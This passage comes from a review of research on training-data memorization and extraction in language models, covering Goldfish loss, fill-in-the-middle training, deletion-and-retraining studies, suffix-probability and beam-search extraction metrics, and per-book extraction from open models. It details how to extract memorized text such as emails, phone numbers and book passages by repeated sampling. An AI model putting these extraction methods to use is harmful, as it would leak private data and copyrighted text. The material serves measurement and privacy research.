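The result also can't be extended beyond 128 copies, or to texts with many slightly different versions. Of 10,672 tests on Gutenberg excerpts, 22 had a Rouge-L of at least 0.7. All 22 were from canonical works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear repeatedly in the ordinary training data. (The team had excluded tables, recipe lists and similar text, where a high score often reflects a template.)

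These failures expose a weakness of the hash. In Apertus, the hash depends on the preceding fifty tokens, and the Gutenberg excerpts have a line break about every 21 tokens. Famous books in particular exist online in many versions with different line breaks. When the line breaks differ, the hash changes and training skips different tokens, so the model can learn from one version the tokens it skipped in another.

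### Early and late copies

The Apertus team planted one set of excerpts during the first 9 trillion tokens of training and another between 9 and 12 trillion. They compared the 5% of excerpts with the highest overlap in each set. The early excerpts scored higher, in some comparisons by 0.1, or 50 tokens. This is the opposite of Hubble's result.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this a potential primacy effect and caution that the texts in the two sets may differ in complexity. The groups are also very small, since 5% of a bucket is 25 early excerpts or 8 late ones.

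The late excerpts may also have been repeated fewer times than the team intended. The data mixture for that stage contained about 9.3 trillion tokens, but the 70-billion-parameter model trained on only 3 trillion of them. If the software sampled evenly from the mixture, the model trained on about a third of the late copies. The early excerpts were in two successive mixtures, which would have brought their repetitions close to the planned number. Hubble compared models that differed only in when the copies appeared, so its result is much stronger evidence about timing.

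### Two training methods, ranked by the same test

The canonical works that Apertus reproduced verbatim show why book excerpts need screening before an experiment. Tobias von Arx and Tanguy Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, screened theirs with a model trained only on web text. They split each book into 4,096-token windows and kept the one with the highest perplexity, which the model was least likely to have memorized. They then removed near-duplicates and windows with a perplexity above 500, most of which were indexes or scanning errors.

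This left 33,720 excerpts, which they divided into 12 buckets, with between 1 and 128 copies of each excerpt. They balanced the buckets so that average perplexity differed by less than 0.001, a smaller difference than random assignment alone would have left. However, the results apply to unusually hard passages and may not hold for a typical page.

The team compared two training methods by training one 3-billion-parameter model with each, on about 103 billion tokens from the same sources. Ordinary left-to-right training always presents a text in its original order. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end, so the model learns to fill a gap using the text on both sides. Developers use it for coding models, which often have to insert lines into an existing file.

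The test used ten windows per excerpt, each with a 100-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. A suffix counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The left-to-right model had 3,279 extractable suffixes and the fill-in-the-middle model had 2,230, out of about 337,000. Both models did much better on the first window of each excerpt than on random windows, which supports the offset effect.

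At 128 copies, however, the fill-in-the-middle model had more extractable suffixes. As the team increased the suffix length from 20 to 50 tokens, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the other model. It also had a slightly higher average Rouge-L, at 0.198 against 0.190.

The likely explanation is that the two training methods repeat excerpts differently. Left-to-right training repeats an excerpt in the same order each time, so the model assigns very high probabilities to the tokens in some long passages. Fill-in-the-middle training cuts each copy at different points, so the model assigns moderate probabilities to more of the text. To reach a suffix probability of 0.1%, a model needs an average probability of about 71% per token over 20 tokens, but 87% over 50. Longer suffixes therefore favour the left-to-right model.

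A tester who used only 50-token suffixes of rarely repeated text would conclude that fill-in-the-middle training reduces memorization, but would conclude the opposite about the same models from 20-token suffixes of text with 128 copies. The exact number of copies at which the ranking changes is uncertain, because von Arx and Dieudonné trained only one model of this size with each method, and ten windows from the same excerpt are not independent observations.

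## Deleted texts that retrained models still complete

The experiments with planted texts add passages to the training data and check whether the model then completes them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) instead found texts that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted texts.

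People often treat a model's completion of a text as evidence that the text was in its training data, especially when the developer keeps that data secret.

### Deletion and retraining

The team trained models with GPT-2's architecture, from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first fifty tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 as the prefix, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25, a suffix half the usual length. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences.

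The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of these sequences, with all fifty tokens identical. The stronger filters worked on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. They deleted any fifty-token window of training text that shared an n-gram with any of the completed sequences. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| What the filter deleted | Training text kept | Sequences still completed |
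|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Windows sharing 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Windows sharing 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Windows sharing 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

After exact deletion, the smallest model still completed 48% of its own list, and the three larger models completed 40% to 41% of theirs. The five-token filter removed almost a third of the corpus. Much of that must have been ordinary text that happened to contain a common phrase, so the model in the last row was trained on substantially different data.

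Liu and colleagues also ran the test with the usual fifty-token prefixes and suffixes. After exact deletion, the retrained model still completed 43% of the sequences, so the short suffixes in the other test don't explain why it can complete deleted text. With the stronger ten-token filter, the longer suffixes did lower the completion rate, from 2.6% to 0.8%.

The team trained five models on the same filtered data to see how much the completions depended on chance. Each model completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the deleted sequences, but only 23% were completed by all five. The second model completed about 82% of the sequences that the first one completed.

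The original list also came from a single training run, so given this variation, a second model trained on the complete data would probably have failed to complete some of the listed texts too. Deletion therefore caused only part of the loss in the other 60%.

### What the surviving texts look like

Some of the deleted texts that retrained models still complete are famous passages that exist online in slightly different forms. One contains the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Deletion removed only exact matches, so another page with the same clause, minus a comma and with "state" in lower case, stayed in the corpus. The random sample of these texts also includes a definition of dyslexia and one of the "Internet of Things", both of which many websites copy from each other.

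Most of the sample, however, consists of templated web pages. One page on a genealogy site has a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, followed by one about the McSweeney family crest. The site has similar pages for many surnames. A model that has memorized the template only has to copy the surname from the prefix, so deleting the McSweeney page from the training data has little effect on whether the model can complete it.

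With the strictest filter, the deleted texts that retrained models still complete are mainly patterns. Most of the 21 examples that Liu and colleagues print repeat a phrase, count upwards, or go through the alphabet or the calendar. One is the ten times table. A few, such as a list of the first American presidents with their terms of office, also require some knowledge.

The team checked this shift in three ways. As the filters became stronger, the original GPT-2 XL could also complete a larger share of the deleted texts that the retrained models still completed. So could a model trained on a separate part of the web collection. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team used as a judge, also classed more of these texts as patterns.

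Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few of the deleted texts that retrained models still completed, searched the corpus for similar text, and found some for each. Their criterion for similarity was loose, since it allowed up to 19 token edits in a fifty-token sequence. For example, a list that began "Article 1, Article 2" counted as similar to one that began "Problem 1, Problem 2".

The filter results are better evidence about the role of similar text. The twenty-token filter removed only about another 0.6% of the corpus beyond exact deletion, but it cut the surviving completions from 40% to 8%. About four-fifths of the completions that survived exact deletion therefore seem to have depended on a small amount of text that shared a long run of tokens with the deleted sequences.

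### The replication on OLMo 2

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none occurred verbatim in its training data.

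The replication followed the original method closely, including its standard test, which splits fifty tokens into a 25-token prefix and a 25-token suffix. The 74.4% therefore applies to 25-token suffixes, not the usual fifty-token ones. The rate is nearly twice that of Liu's models, but this doesn't mean that OLMo is nearly twice as prone to completing deleted texts. OLMo trained on about six times as much text, which leaves more room for near-duplicates, and the rate depends heavily on which sequences are on the list. The replication confirms that the effect occurs in another model and corpus, but it adds little to our knowledge of its size.

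### Learning a text from altered fragments

The near-duplicates in the first experiment were accidental. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether someone could produce the same effect on purpose. They chose recent texts, including a news article and a company blog post, that the models had almost certainly never trained on. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on many distorted versions of each text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original.

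Many of the models trained on distorted copies could reproduce the original text, sometimes word for word. Larger models generally did better, and some kinds of distortion made recovery much easier than others. If the distortions fall in different places, the copies together contain the whole text. Similarly, Apertus reproduced some canonical works because Goldfish loss skipped different tokens in different editions during training.

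An n-gram search of this fine-tuning data would find no copy of the article. Developers use similar searches to check whether benchmark questions have leaked into their training data, so a dishonest developer could train on disguised questions and still report no overlap. Liu and colleagues did not find natural text that had this effect. Only someone who already had the complete original could make their distorted versions.

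### Does a completion prove that the text was in the training data?

If a model can complete a text after every exact copy has been removed from its training data, completion alone doesn't prove that a copy was there. Liu and colleagues extend this argument to any definition of membership based on n-gram overlap with a fixed n, because a large n misses near-duplicates, while a small n counts unrelated texts that share a stock phrase.

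How much the argument weakens a particular completion depends on the text. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a genealogy page was or wasn't in the training data, and that the model completes such pages 40% as often when they were absent. After a successful completion, the probability that the page was present is

1 / (1 + 0.4) ≈ 71%

which is only a modest gain on 50%. For a page of an obscure novel, with no near-duplicates and no template, the model would almost never succeed without training on it. A completion is then very strong evidence that the model trained on that page or a close copy. The 40% figure comes from a list that favours templates and widely copied text, and it would be a mistake to apply it to novels.

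Cooper and colleagues object to the argument on two grounds. (Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both papers.) First, they argue that near-duplicates are training data. Under their definition, a sequence is a member if the training data contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance of it. The model has seen the content, even if the punctuation or wording differed slightly. A retrained model that recites the Sixth Amendment has therefore memorized it from the other copies and is not a counterexample.

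This is persuasive for the famous passages, and it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they looked for neighbours. Cooper and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that the Liu team did not remove near-duplicates from the texts it treated as non-members. That is true of the exact filter, but the stronger filters deleted the near-duplicates from the training data, and completions fell to a few percent or less.

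Some texts are also hard to classify under this definition. One deleted text that a retrained model still completes is an advertisement for custom essays, which repeats the essay's title in its prefix and suffix. Its nearest neighbours have the same wording with different titles. The title has seven words, so with a tolerance of five tokens the advertisement would probably count as a non-member, even though the model has obviously memorized the template. A larger tolerance would include it, along with many texts that are only loosely related. The distorted fragments are even harder to classify, because a version with random tokens scattered through it isn't a near-duplicate under any sensible tolerance.

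Liu and colleagues think that choosing a different distance measure would not fully solve the problem. Comparing token sequences ignores how the training data was produced. If a developer scrambles an article and trains a model on the result, the model has learned from the article even if a search for near-duplicates finds no match.

The second objection is that the conclusion is too strong. Any claim of memorization is relative to a test procedure and a baseline, so the failures of one procedure don't discredit a calibrated test that compares each text with similar unseen text. This objection holds against the general claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, but Liu and colleagues claim only that completing a string doesn't show that the exact string was in the training data. They report a high overlap between the texts a model completes and the texts it was trained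 on, and they describe the sequences that retrained models still complete as largely benign and rare.

The two teams therefore disagree more about what "in the training data" means than about the facts. Near-duplicates in the training data are usually enough for a rights holder who wants to know whether a model learned from a book. They don't show that a developer copied a particular website, because the model may have memorized the same words from another site.

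The first experiment also matters in practice, whichever definition is used. Researchers judge methods for making a model forget data by comparing them with retraining from scratch without that data. In this experiment, the retrained model still produced 40% of the outputs. A developer who wants to stop a model from reciting a passage therefore has to find and remove the near-duplicates too, or block the output.

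### Comparing models trained with and without a text

Deleting a text and retraining is one way to separate memory from predictability. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score for individual documents:

counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

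Accuracy here is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. A document that every model predicts well scores near zero, and so does one that no model can learn.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300, so the same 400 models could score every document in a collection. Training a separate pair of models for each document would have taken too much compute. Their design still required 1,200 training runs, which was feasible only because the models had 112 million parameters and each collection had about two million documents.

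Templated text can score low even when a model completes it. A news item about new stock options, which recurs with different company names and prices, scored 0.036, so training on that particular item raised accuracy by less than four percentage points. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. Zhang and colleagues don't use these scores to calculate what share of completions are false alarms, because the score is continuous and doesn't require the model to recite anything.

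They found that documents with more duplicates tend to have lower scores, the reverse of the trend in prefix-completion tests. The sampling explains why. If a document has ten near-duplicates and each enters a model's training data with a probability of one quarter, the chance that a model "trained without" the document has still seen at least one of them is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The two groups of models have then had almost the same training, and the difference between them is small.

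A low score can therefore mean that the text is predictable or that it has many copies. The Sixth Amendment would score close to zero even if every model could recite it. The score is useful for its original purpose, finding private details that occur in a single document, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can reproduce a famous book. The absolute values also don't carry over to large models. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data, and their models began to overfit after about five.

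### Comparing a suffix's own prefix with unrelated ones

The prior-aware score of Tiwari and colleagues, P(s | p) / P(s), avoids retraining altogether, because it compares a suffix's own prefix with random ones in a single model. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | p) / P(s) = P(p | s) / P(p)

so a high ratio also means that the suffix points strongly to this particular prefix. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of many sentences about an unnamed man and points to none of them.

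Tiwari and colleagues checked their score against counterfactual memorization using 50 Wikipedia passages that end in a name. They trained a small GPT-2 model on the full text, then retrained it once for each passage with that passage removed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers reasonably describe their score as a way to rank texts rather than a replacement for measuring counterfactual memorization.

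The prior-aware score takes far less computation than the retraining experiment, which needed another trained model for each additional text. The score needs 5,000 random prefixes per suffix, and the team repeated this five times, so each suffix still took 25,000 probability calculations, compared with a single run in the usual test.

The score reclassified 55% to 90% of the extractable sequences from OPT and Llama as common text. The results for fifty-token suffixes are based on few sequences. In the OPT models, only 4 to 29 of the sampled sequences with suffixes of that length counted as memorized, depending on the model and the threshold.

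The estimate of P(s) is also unreliable for long suffixes. If a template follows one prefix in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 prefixes has about a 95% chance of including none of those it follows. The average is then too low, and the template looks specific to its prefix. Something like this may have happened with the high-scoring examples, which include a shop's refund terms. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these texts appear verbatim several times on the web. One of the lowest scores belongs to a scene from a novel in which a ship's purser interviews a woman named Emma, although that scene would rarely follow random web text.

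### Are memorization estimates exaggerated?

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that recall-based tests greatly overstate how much training data models memorize. They propose contextual memorization, a stricter measure than the counterfactual one. It counts a text as memorized only when the model's loss on that text falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches on it at any point in training.

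The difference between counterfactual and contextual memorization matters while a model is still learning. Suppose that after three passes, the loss on a sentence is 1.5 for a model trained on it and 2.0 for a model trained without it, so counterfactual memorization has begun. If the second model's loss later falls to 1.2 because it has learned more of the language, the earlier 1.5 was not contextual memorization, since a model can reach a lower loss without training on the sentence.

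Ghosh and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial languages with known grammars, where they could control how often each string occurs. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorized first under a conventional loss threshold, after six passes, and the rarest last, after twelve. The order was reversed under the contextual memorization criterion. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so the model can learn to predict it without having seen it.

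Computing the measure exactly requires retraining the model without each string. For the artificial languages, the team instead used a test string of similar frequency, which gave a good approximation. It is less clear what could serve as the substitute for a paragraph from a web page.

Their case against existing estimates for natural text relies on completions they consider predictable or common. Many of the examples are convincing, such as runs of consecutive dates, numbered function arguments and an endlessly repeated "lorem ipsum". But they also include a software licence and a passage from the Acts of the Apostles about "cloven tongues like as of fire". Knowledge of English grammar isn't enough to produce that passage, which the model has memorized from many copies.

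If "exaggerated" refers only to counting predictable text as memorized, the evidence suggests that ordinary prefix-completion tests need a smaller correction. Only about 3% of the largest Pythia model's matches fitted the template rules of Prashanth and colleagues, although those rules missed some obvious templates. In the GPT-Neo experiment, the GPT-2 baseline scored 6%, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo. In Liu's experiment, only 1% of the completions remained after five-token filtering. That figure probably understates the predictable share, because the filter also deleted many of the lists from which a model learns to count. The correction becomes very large only if widely copied text is also excluded, even though a model that recites a licence or a Bible verse has stored the words.

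## Sampling many times and allowing small differences

Predictable and widely copied text can raise an extraction rate, but the standard test also misses memorized text. It takes only one greedy answer from the model, although most users get sampled text and can ask again. It rejects any difference from the original, although a page of a novel with a missing comma is still recognizably that page.

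*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) calculates how often sampling would produce the suffix, instead of checking a single greedy answer. Carlini and colleagues had avoided random sampling because it produces more varied text, which makes a match less likely. That makes sense for a tester who samples once, but an attacker who can sample a thousand times may get a match even if each attempt is unlikely to produce one.

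### Suffix probability

The suffix probability, q, is a product with one factor for each token of the suffix:

q = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉)

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct token when all the text before it is correct too.

The tester can calculate q without generating any text. In a single run, a language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position in a passage. The tester therefore enters the prefix and the true suffix together, looks up the probability of the correct token at each of the fifty suffix positions, and multiplies these probabilities. (Software usually adds their logarithms instead, because the product of fifty small numbers can be too small for a computer to store accurately.) This method takes no more computation than the greedy test, which has to generate fifty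 tokens one after another. The same run also gives q for other ways of dividing the passage into prefix and suffix, whereas the greedy test needs a new run for each prefix length.

The result depends on the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues mostly used top-k sampling with k = 40, which picks at random from the forty most probable tokens at each step. This method sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining forty probabilities to sum to one. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top forty, q is zero.

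Three invented suffixes of fifty tokens show how far q and the greedy test can disagree:

| Token probabilities | Greedy test | Suffix probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every token has 90% | Match | 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% |
| Every token ranks first, with 50% | Match | 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 49 tokens are certain; one has 49%, against a rival with 51% | No match | 49% |

The standard test counts the suffix in the second row as extracted, although the chance of it appearing even once in a trillion samples is less than 0.1%. The suffix in the third row appears in about half of all samples but fails the test.

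Real models produce cases like the one in the third row. In one sequence that Hayes and colleagues tested on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correct token ranked first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text, but the suffix probability was 16.2%.

Some of their other examples are weaker evidence of memorization. In one, a Wikipedia entry on a Polish village, the greedy output placed the village south-west of a nearby town instead of east. The correct suffix had a probability of 9.74%. Many Wikipedia entries use this wording, and a model that knew only the template and guessed among eight compass directions would be right about one time in eight (12.5%). Sampling many times makes a match more likely through guessing as well as through recall.

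Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted how many tokens in each suffix the model did not rank first when given the correct preceding text. They tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 sequences from each of seven sources in the Pile. On average, 10.5% of the suffixes had no such token, which means greedy decoding would reproduce them exactly, 8.2% had one and 10.6% had two. Near misses, with one or two such tokens, were therefore nearly twice as common as greedy matches. But the suffixes were only ten tokens long, and the count has no control group, so many of the near misses may be predictable text.

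### How many samples it takes

If one sample has a probability q of matching, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a sequence *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n samples have a probability of at least p of containing the suffix at least once:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

Solving for n gives the number of samples needed:

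n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Suffix probability | Samples for a 50% chance of a match | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A suffix with a probability of 0.1% appears once in 1,000 samples on average, but a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 samples.

To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues used a Pythia model to generate 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed matches agreed with the calculated ones.

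The criterion seems to have two settings, but it amounts to a single cut-off for q, since the first inequality is the same as

q ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Different pairs of n and p can therefore express the same standard. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular pair. A developer might accept a model producing a stock phrase after ten attempts, but not a credit card number after 10,000, because a thief can check each candidate number and discard the wrong ones. Limiting each user's queries caps n, but several people can still pool their attempts.

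### Greedy and sampled rates compared

The main experiments used 10,000 sequences from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. Prefixes and suffixes were each fifty tokens long. The models were four sizes of Pythia and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Further tests covered Wikipedia and GitHub text, and the OPT and Llama model families. For OPT and Llama, the team had to use web pages that may not have been in the training data.

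Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the email suffixes from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. With unlimited samples, the rates levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%.

For the smaller model, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes had a probability of exactly zero because at least one token fell outside the top forty. Its 9.04% maximum is therefore roughly the share of suffixes that top-40 sampling could produce, including some that would take an impractically large number of attempts. If the team had sampled from all tokens, every suffix would have had some chance and the maximum would have been 100%. The sevenfold gap between 1.3% and 9.04% reflects the choice of k more than what an attacker could extract.

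Comparisons at realistic numbers of samples are more useful. If a 10% chance of a match is enough to count a passage as memorized, the sampling rate overtakes the greedy rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter model after about three samples. Requiring a 50% chance raises this to more than 17 samples, and requiring near certainty (99.9%) raises it to more than 169. With fewer samples than the chosen probability requires, the greedy rate overstates what a user would see.

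A 50% chance in 17 samples and a 99.9% chance in 169 both correspond to a suffix probability of about 4%. So for this model, the greedy test counts about as many emails as a 4% cut-off would, though not necessarily the same ones.

The equivalent cut-off changes with model size. Hayes and colleagues report that, at p = 0.9, sampling overtakes the greedy rate after 150 samples in the 1-billion-parameter model and after 40 in the 12-billion one, which correspond to suffix probabilities of about 1.5% and 5.6%. A greedy test is therefore stricter for the larger model, so comparing greedy rates understates how much memorization grows with size.

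The greedy rate can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia with 1 billion parameters had a higher greedy rate on the emails than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion, but when Hayes and colleagues used suffix probabilities, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples they tried. The gap between greedy and sampled rates was also larger for phone numbers with more copies in the Pile.

A low enough cut-off will count text as memorized even if the model has never seen it. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters. With 500,000 samples and p = 0.9, which means a cut-off of about 1 in 220,000 for the suffix's probability, the rate was 0.3% for these emails and 4.4% for Enron. The difference is large, but the control is rough, because spam and office correspondence are different kinds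 of writing and Enron employees may have used more standard signatures and disclaimers. Finding the lowest probability that counts as evidence of memorization requires unseen text that closely resembles the training text.

### Accepting small differences

A suffix probability still covers only the exact suffix. To include small differences, the tester can set a maximum edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original. The relevant probability is then the sum over every continuation within that distance:

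near-verbatim probability = Σ P(continuation | prefix), for all continuations within the allowed distance

Calculating this sum directly is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a fifty-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, and even more if insertions and deletions count.

The tester could instead sample many continuations and count how many are close enough to the original text. But if the true probability is 0.1%, 3,000 samples will contain only about three matches, too few for a good estimate. Taking 100,000 samples would give about 100 matches and a typical error of about 10%, but that is a huge amount of computation for a single sequence.

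In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues published a much cheaper method based on beam search. It works as follows:

1. Start with the prefix and extend it by each of the forty most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the others.
3. Extend each of the 20 by its own forty most probable tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the candidates are fifty tokens long. After the last step, keep all 800.
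5. Discard every candidate that is more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability. The search calculates each candidate's probability exactly and counts no candidate twice, so including any continuation it missed could only raise the total.

The bound is useful because a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must stay close to the model's first choices, where beam search concentrates. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most 50%, and ten factors of 50% bring the product below 0.1%, so the continuation can depart from the top-ranked token at no more than nine of the fifty positions. By similar reasoning, it can use a token from outside the top ten at most twice. Beam search can still drop a good candidate whose first tokens have low probability, in which case the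 bound may be far too low or even zero.

The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In one test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it found 89% of the probability that Cooper and colleagues had estimated from 10,000 samples. A variant discards candidates as soon as they can no longer end up within five edits of the original, which saves time on text the model hasn't memorized.

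A Llama model with 13 billion parameters gave the exact suffix of another *Gatsby* passage a probability of 14.3%. The greedy output differed slightly and had a probability of 14.8%, so the passage failed the standard test. Together, the exact suffix and all the near-verbatim versions that the search found had a probability of at least 71.6%.

Cooper and colleagues then compared four ways of counting on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2. The suffix counted as extractable under sampling if its probability was at least 0.1%. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, gave these rates:

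| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The two changes together quadrupled the rate, and allowing small differences contributed slightly more than sampling did. A tester with limited compute could therefore keep greedy decoding and measure the edit distance of its output, which adds almost no computation and here found 63% as many passages as the full method. The looser rules produced few false matches, since rates on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training stayed near zero under all four rules.

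Many of the additional matches differ from the original text only in trivial details. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,606 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.1% threshold only when the team allowed small differences. For 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero. In one case, the near-verbatim version differed from the exact suffix only in a space after a dash, and it had a probability of 77.7%. The test sequences overlap, so a single odd space in the book file can affect many of them, and the 1,606 sequences come from far fewer separate passages.

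Five edits in fifty tokens can also change the facts. Hayes and colleagues list a Wikipedia entry on a Japanese handball player among the greedy failures. The model wrote that he competed in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics, and the two texts differ by 10% of their tokens, or five edits, so the near-verbatim rule would accept the output. That is reasonable when checking whether a model has copied a novel, since a few altered words hardly matter. An exact match is the better test for a phone number or a password, because one wrong character makes the output useless.

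### The same prefix in other contexts

All these probabilities apply to a prompt that contains only the prefix. In real applications, instructions or retrieved documents often come before it. Satvaty and colleagues found that this added text can change which passages count as extractable, though less so when the prefix is long.

They compared the passages that passed their threshold with the prefix alone to those that passed with a related document before the prefix. In Llama 3, with 32-token prefixes, 72% of the passages that passed in either condition passed in both. With 128-token prefixes, the overlap was 91%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Testing with only a short prefix therefore misses some of what a model can reproduce in use.

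In some cases, adding a document before the prefix made a passage far more probable. After a 32-token prefix from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", which calls the urn a "bride of quietness", the next lines had a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion. The probability rose to about 1 in 6,700 when the researchers put a retrieved text before the prefix that included a question about the right word for someone who loves silence.

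Satvaty and colleagues used a permissive threshold of about 1 in 9 million for a 32-token suffix because they wanted to study borderline cases. This is roughly 10,000 times lower than the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues used, so most users would never see many of the passages that meet it. Satvaty and colleagues found the same pattern at stricter thresholds.

Chat formatting had a much larger effect than the added documents. When the researchers presented the prefix as a user's message and scored the suffix as the assistant's reply, measured memorization dropped sharply in all three models. In training, the suffix had followed the prefix with no change of speaker. A low score in chat format is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text.

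### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in an order that can vary between runs. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the (n, p) criterion to these models in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. The tester can blank out any set of tokens, not just the end of a passage, and calculates the probability that at least one of n attempts restores them all. Because the order of filling affects the result, one run is no longer enough to calculate q, and the tester has to average over many orders.

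The number of steps a model takes to fill in blanks also affects the chance of an exact match. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks and considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. If it fills both at once, it chooses each word independently and writes "New York" only 25% of the time. If it fills one and then the other, the first word determines the second, and it writes "New York" 50% of the time. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling, finer steps never reduce the chance of an exact match, provided that additional correct context never makes the right tokens less probable. In their experiments, exact recovery rose with the number of steps.

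They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, and then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They tested whether each model could complete 3,000 email addresses from the 100 tokens before each address. With 10,000 attempts and p = 0.5, the left-to-right model had 213 extractable addresses. The diffusion model had 16 when it filled one token at a time and none when it filled all the blanks at once.

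The comparison somewhat favours the diffusion model, because left-to-right models are trained to complete prefixes. The diffusion model might reveal more if the tester supplied text on both sides of the address. Company addresses also often follow a pattern based on the employee's name, so either model may have constructed some of them instead of recalling them. Diffusion models are not safe in general. An 8-billion-parameter one, which had trained on about 150 times as much text before the same fine-tuning, reproduced 179 addresses. It also completed 23 of 3,000 phone numbers, compared with five for the small left-to-right model.

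## Two hundred books in fourteen open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorization one book at a time, because an extraction rate for a whole training set doesn't show whether a model has memorized a particular book. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized several almost completely.

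The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing networks and forms part of the Pile. Ten of the models, all from the Pythia and Llama families, were trained on it. The developers of three others (DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B) have not disclosed whether they used it. The fourteenth, Phi 4, served as a control.

The team drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 themselves. Their picks included bestsellers, some obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. When they noticed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized certain very popular books, they added more bestsellers. The results therefore describe individual titles and can't show what share of Books3 a model has memorized.

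### A window every ten characters

The method repeats the prefix-completion test throughout a book. The tester takes the first 100 tokens, uses the first fifty as the prefix and the other fifty as the suffix, and calculates the suffix probability under top-40 sampling. The tester then moves the starting point ten characters forward and repeats the calculation on the 100 tokens that follow it. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping sequences.

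The team wanted this much overlap because they did not know how the developers had cut the books into training sequences. Recall can depend heavily on where the prefix begins, as Xu and colleagues found with Gutenberg excerpts, and starting a new prefix every ten characters tests many starting points around every passage. Counting positions in characters also makes it possible to compare models that tokenize text differently.

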